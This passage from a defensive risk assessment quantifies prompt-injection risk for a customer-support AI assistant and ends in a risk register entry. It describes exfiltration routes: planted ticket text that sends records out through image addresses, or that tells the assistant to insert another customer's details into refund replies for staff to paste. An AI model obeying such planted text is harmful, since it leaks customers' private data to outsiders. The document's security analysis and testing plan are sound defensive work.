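No one has published losses from planted text, so the company has to compare L with the cost of other security incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored, draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. For firms with revenue under $100 million, the median loss was $357,000 and the 95th percentile was $9.1 million. The range assumed for L has a median of $200,000, which looks a little low, and a 95th percentile of $2 million, which looks much too low.

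A lognormal distribution fitted to the figures for smaller firms has a mean of about $2.5 million. Using this mean for L raises the expected loss to about $228,000 a year for version 1 and $9,100 for version 2. The fit doesn't seem to exaggerate the largest losses, since the same method gives a mean of $11 million for firms of all sizes, below the $14 million that Cyentia Institute reports.

Public records over-represent expensive incidents, though, because firms can often keep cheap ones private. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) avoids this problem because it covers businesses whether or not their breaches became public. Among businesses whose most disruptive breach had a concrete outcome, such as lost money or data, the median reported cost of that breach was £560 and the 95th percentile was £15,000. Both figures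 are below the low end of L.

The survey has the opposite weakness. It covers everything from a briefly slow website to stolen data, and most respondents are small. DSIT warns that a survey of this size has trouble capturing rare, very expensive incidents. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* also points out that the costs are what respondents believed they had lost. Many firms don't track these costs. For a theft of customer records, the Cyentia figures are probably closer, since the company may have to tell its customers and a regulator.

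KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), written for the UK government, agrees with Cyentia. This is weak confirmation, because KPMG built its model on Cyentia's 2022 data, mostly from the US, and calls the results indicative only. The report estimates that a significant attack costs a UK business £194,729 on average, or £329,103 for a medium-sized firm in the information sector, the closest match to this company. The second figure is roughly twice the median of L. Both averages are geometric means, which a few huge losses don't pull up, so they are comparable with a median.

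A bigger difficulty is deciding what kind of incident this would be. Cyentia Institute puts the median loss for 2024 at $1.3 million for system intrusions and $6,900 for accidental disclosures and insider misuse, a nearly 200-fold difference. Planted text resembles an intrusion because an outsider steals the data on purpose, but also an accidental disclosure because the company's own software hands over a record without a break-in. The limited amount of text an image address can carry suggests a small theft, but one ticket may be retrieved in hundreds of sessions.

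The assumed range is therefore defensible only if the company limits how many records the assistant can open. Without such a limit, the top of the range for L should be about $9 million. The register entry gives the expected loss under both ranges.

### Why the comparison is steadier than the estimate

Dividing the expected loss for version 1 by the loss for version 2 cancels everything except E:

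(A × R × F × 0.5 × L) / (A × R × F × 0.02 × L) = 0.5 / 0.02 = 25.

If the company attracts ten times as many attackers as expected, both versions become ten times as risky. Changing the range for L multiplied both losses by about 4.7 and left the ratio at 25. Dependence between the other factors doesn't change the ratio either.

Both versions would face the same attackers and hold the same records, so it makes sense to compare them using the same draws of A, R, F and L. Version 1's loss is then 25 times version 2's every time, so version 2 is safer even though the two intervals for events a year overlap. Drawing separate values for each version would make sense for two unrelated companies, but here it would misleadingly give version 2 the higher loss in about 14% of comparisons.

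The ratio is still only as reliable as the two values of E, and both are guesses. The next table shows how the ratio changes if the value for version 2 is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| E for version 2 | Expected loss a year, version 2 | Version 1's loss as a multiple | Average saving from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $200 | 250 | $48,800 |
| 0.02 | $2,000 | 25 | $47,000 |
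| 0.2 | $19,600 | 2.5 | $29,400 |

Version 2 is still preferable under this test, but the difference is no longer 25-fold. A value of 0.2 for E is plausible because staff paste the assistant's answers into their replies. An attacker could plant a ticket that tells the assistant to include another customer's details in any answer about a refund. The attacker would then ask about a refund and wait for the reply. If attackers switched to this method and staff missed the extra details one time in five, E would be 0.2.

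The same trick works in version 1, so every route out of version 2 is also a route out of version 1. An attacker who knows the routes can do at least as well against version 1, so E for version 1 can't be lower than E for version 2. This argument is more reliable than either number, because it depends only on how the company built the two versions.

The cancellation also assumes that the other factors are the same for both versions, but L may differ. A pasted reply might reveal one customer's details to one person, while an image could send out a record every time the assistant displayed it. In that case, a thief who had to use replies would also steal less, and the ratio would understate the benefit of version 2.

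Severity weights would show a much smaller difference. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) compares defences by recalculating the exploitability part of a CVSS score. In its analysis of prompt injection, a control that raises attack complexity from low to high cuts that part from 3.89 to 2.22. CVSS has only those two levels of complexity, so the reduction is 43% whether the control stops half of the attacks or nearly all of them. The score can therefore rank version 2 ahead of version 1 but can't show a 25-fold difference between them.

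The company needs the saving in dollars, not just a ratio, to decide whether version 2 is worth its cost. Suppose version 2 costs about $3,000 a year in staff time because staff can't see customers' screenshots in the answers. The average saving of $47,000 is much larger, but in about four draws out of ten the saving is less than $3,000 because attacks are rare or cause small losses. Averaged over the other factors, each campaign costs the company about $8,300 with version 1, so version 2 pays for itself if the company attracts more than about 0.4 campaigns a year. That is just below the bottom of the assumed range for A, so the company can choose version 2 now without measuring anything else.

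### What to measure next

After choosing version 2, we still need to decide whether its risk is low enough to accept. Each factor's share of the uncertainty is its σ² divided by the sum of σ² across all factors. σ is proportional to log(high/low), and squaring it makes a wide range count for much more than a moderate one. In the last column, E for version 2 also has a 90% range, from 0.002 to 0.2, instead of a fixed value.

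| Factor | High end divided by low end | Share for annual loss, E fixed | Share for events a year, E fixed | Share for events a year, E uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 43% | Not used | Not used |
| A | 40 | 27% | 48% | 27% |
| R | 16 | 15% | 27% | 15% |
| F | 15 | 15% | 26% | 15% |
| E, version 2 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 43% |

L ranks first for annual loss and A ranks first for events, but neither is a good one to measure next. More reading about breaches would narrow L only slightly, because the studies disagree widely about which incidents to count. The company can lower L directly by limiting how many records one session can open. Measuring A takes months of ticket logs, so logging should start at once, but the result won't be ready before launch.

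R is the easiest to measure, but measuring it would narrow the estimate of annual loss only a little. If marker tickets reduced its range from 16-fold to threefold, the interval for annual loss would shrink from a factor of 34 on each side of the median to a factor of 27.

E has no share in the middle columns only because the calculation held it fixed. Giving E a range makes it the largest source of uncertainty about how often thefts will happen, and raises version 2's expected loss from $2,000 to about $5,000 a year. The company should therefore measure E for version 2 next. A test takes days, and the company can close any route the test finds.

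The company would run the script that always obeys on a copy of version 2 with invented customer records, each containing a unique marker string. The script can't test the staff, so the company could insert a different (invented) customer's details into 50 draft answers during a training exercise and count how many replies would have gone out with them. If none did, the 95% upper bound for that route would be about 6%, or three times the assumed E. If ten did, the estimate for that route would be about 20%, and the company would need a check for other customers' details before a reply is sent.

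Replacing the script with the real model would then measure F. *AgentSecBench* (2026) is a good template for this. It scores whether a model broke its instructions separately from whether a marker string leaked, which keeps F and E separate. It also pairs every attack with a harmless version of the same task, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't appear both safe and useful. It uses a program for scoring rather than a language-model judge.

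Some runs will crash or produce unreadable output. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) handles these by calculating the result twice, once counting every unclear run as safe and once counting them all as failures. If the model follows the planted text in four of 200 runs and ten are unclear, the measured rate is between 2% and 7%. Leaving out the unclear runs would give 2.1% and hide most of that range.

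### The register entry

Quinn and colleagues describe a risk register backed by longer risk detail records. The entry below is closer to a detail record, since a one-line version would leave out the assumptions. The risk's owner should be someone who can switch the assistant off, here the head of customer support. The security lead maintains the estimate but doesn't run the service.

| Field | Entry |
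|---|---|
| Event | Planted text in a support ticket causes at least one customer record to reach an outsider within twelve months, noticed or not |
| Decision | Launch version 2, which displays no external images or links |
| Estimated frequency | Mean 0.004 events a year; 90% interval 0.00007 to 0.014, too narrow if the factors rise and fall together or E is wrong |
| Expected loss | About $2,000 a year, or $9,000 with Cyentia's figures for smaller firms; about $20,000 if E is 0.2 and L is as assumed |
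| Comparison | Version 1: about $49,000 a year, or $228,000 with Cyentia's figures |
| Assumptions | A 0.5 to 20; R 0.05 to 0.8; F 0.02 to 0.3; E 0.02; L $20,000 to $2 million; independent factors; all ranges are judgements |
| Weakest assumption | E, because staff may paste another customer's details into a reply |
| Owner | Head of customer support; the security lead maintains the estimate |
| Next actions | Test version 2's exits and the staff's replies before launch; limit the records one session can open; start logging planted text in tickets |
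| Reassess at once if | The assistant displays external content again, gains a tool that sends or writes, or starts reading every new ticket; the model or its instructions change; the logs show five campaigns in a quarter, which matches the top of the range for A; a test or a real incident reveals a new exit |
| Expires | Twelve months after launch |
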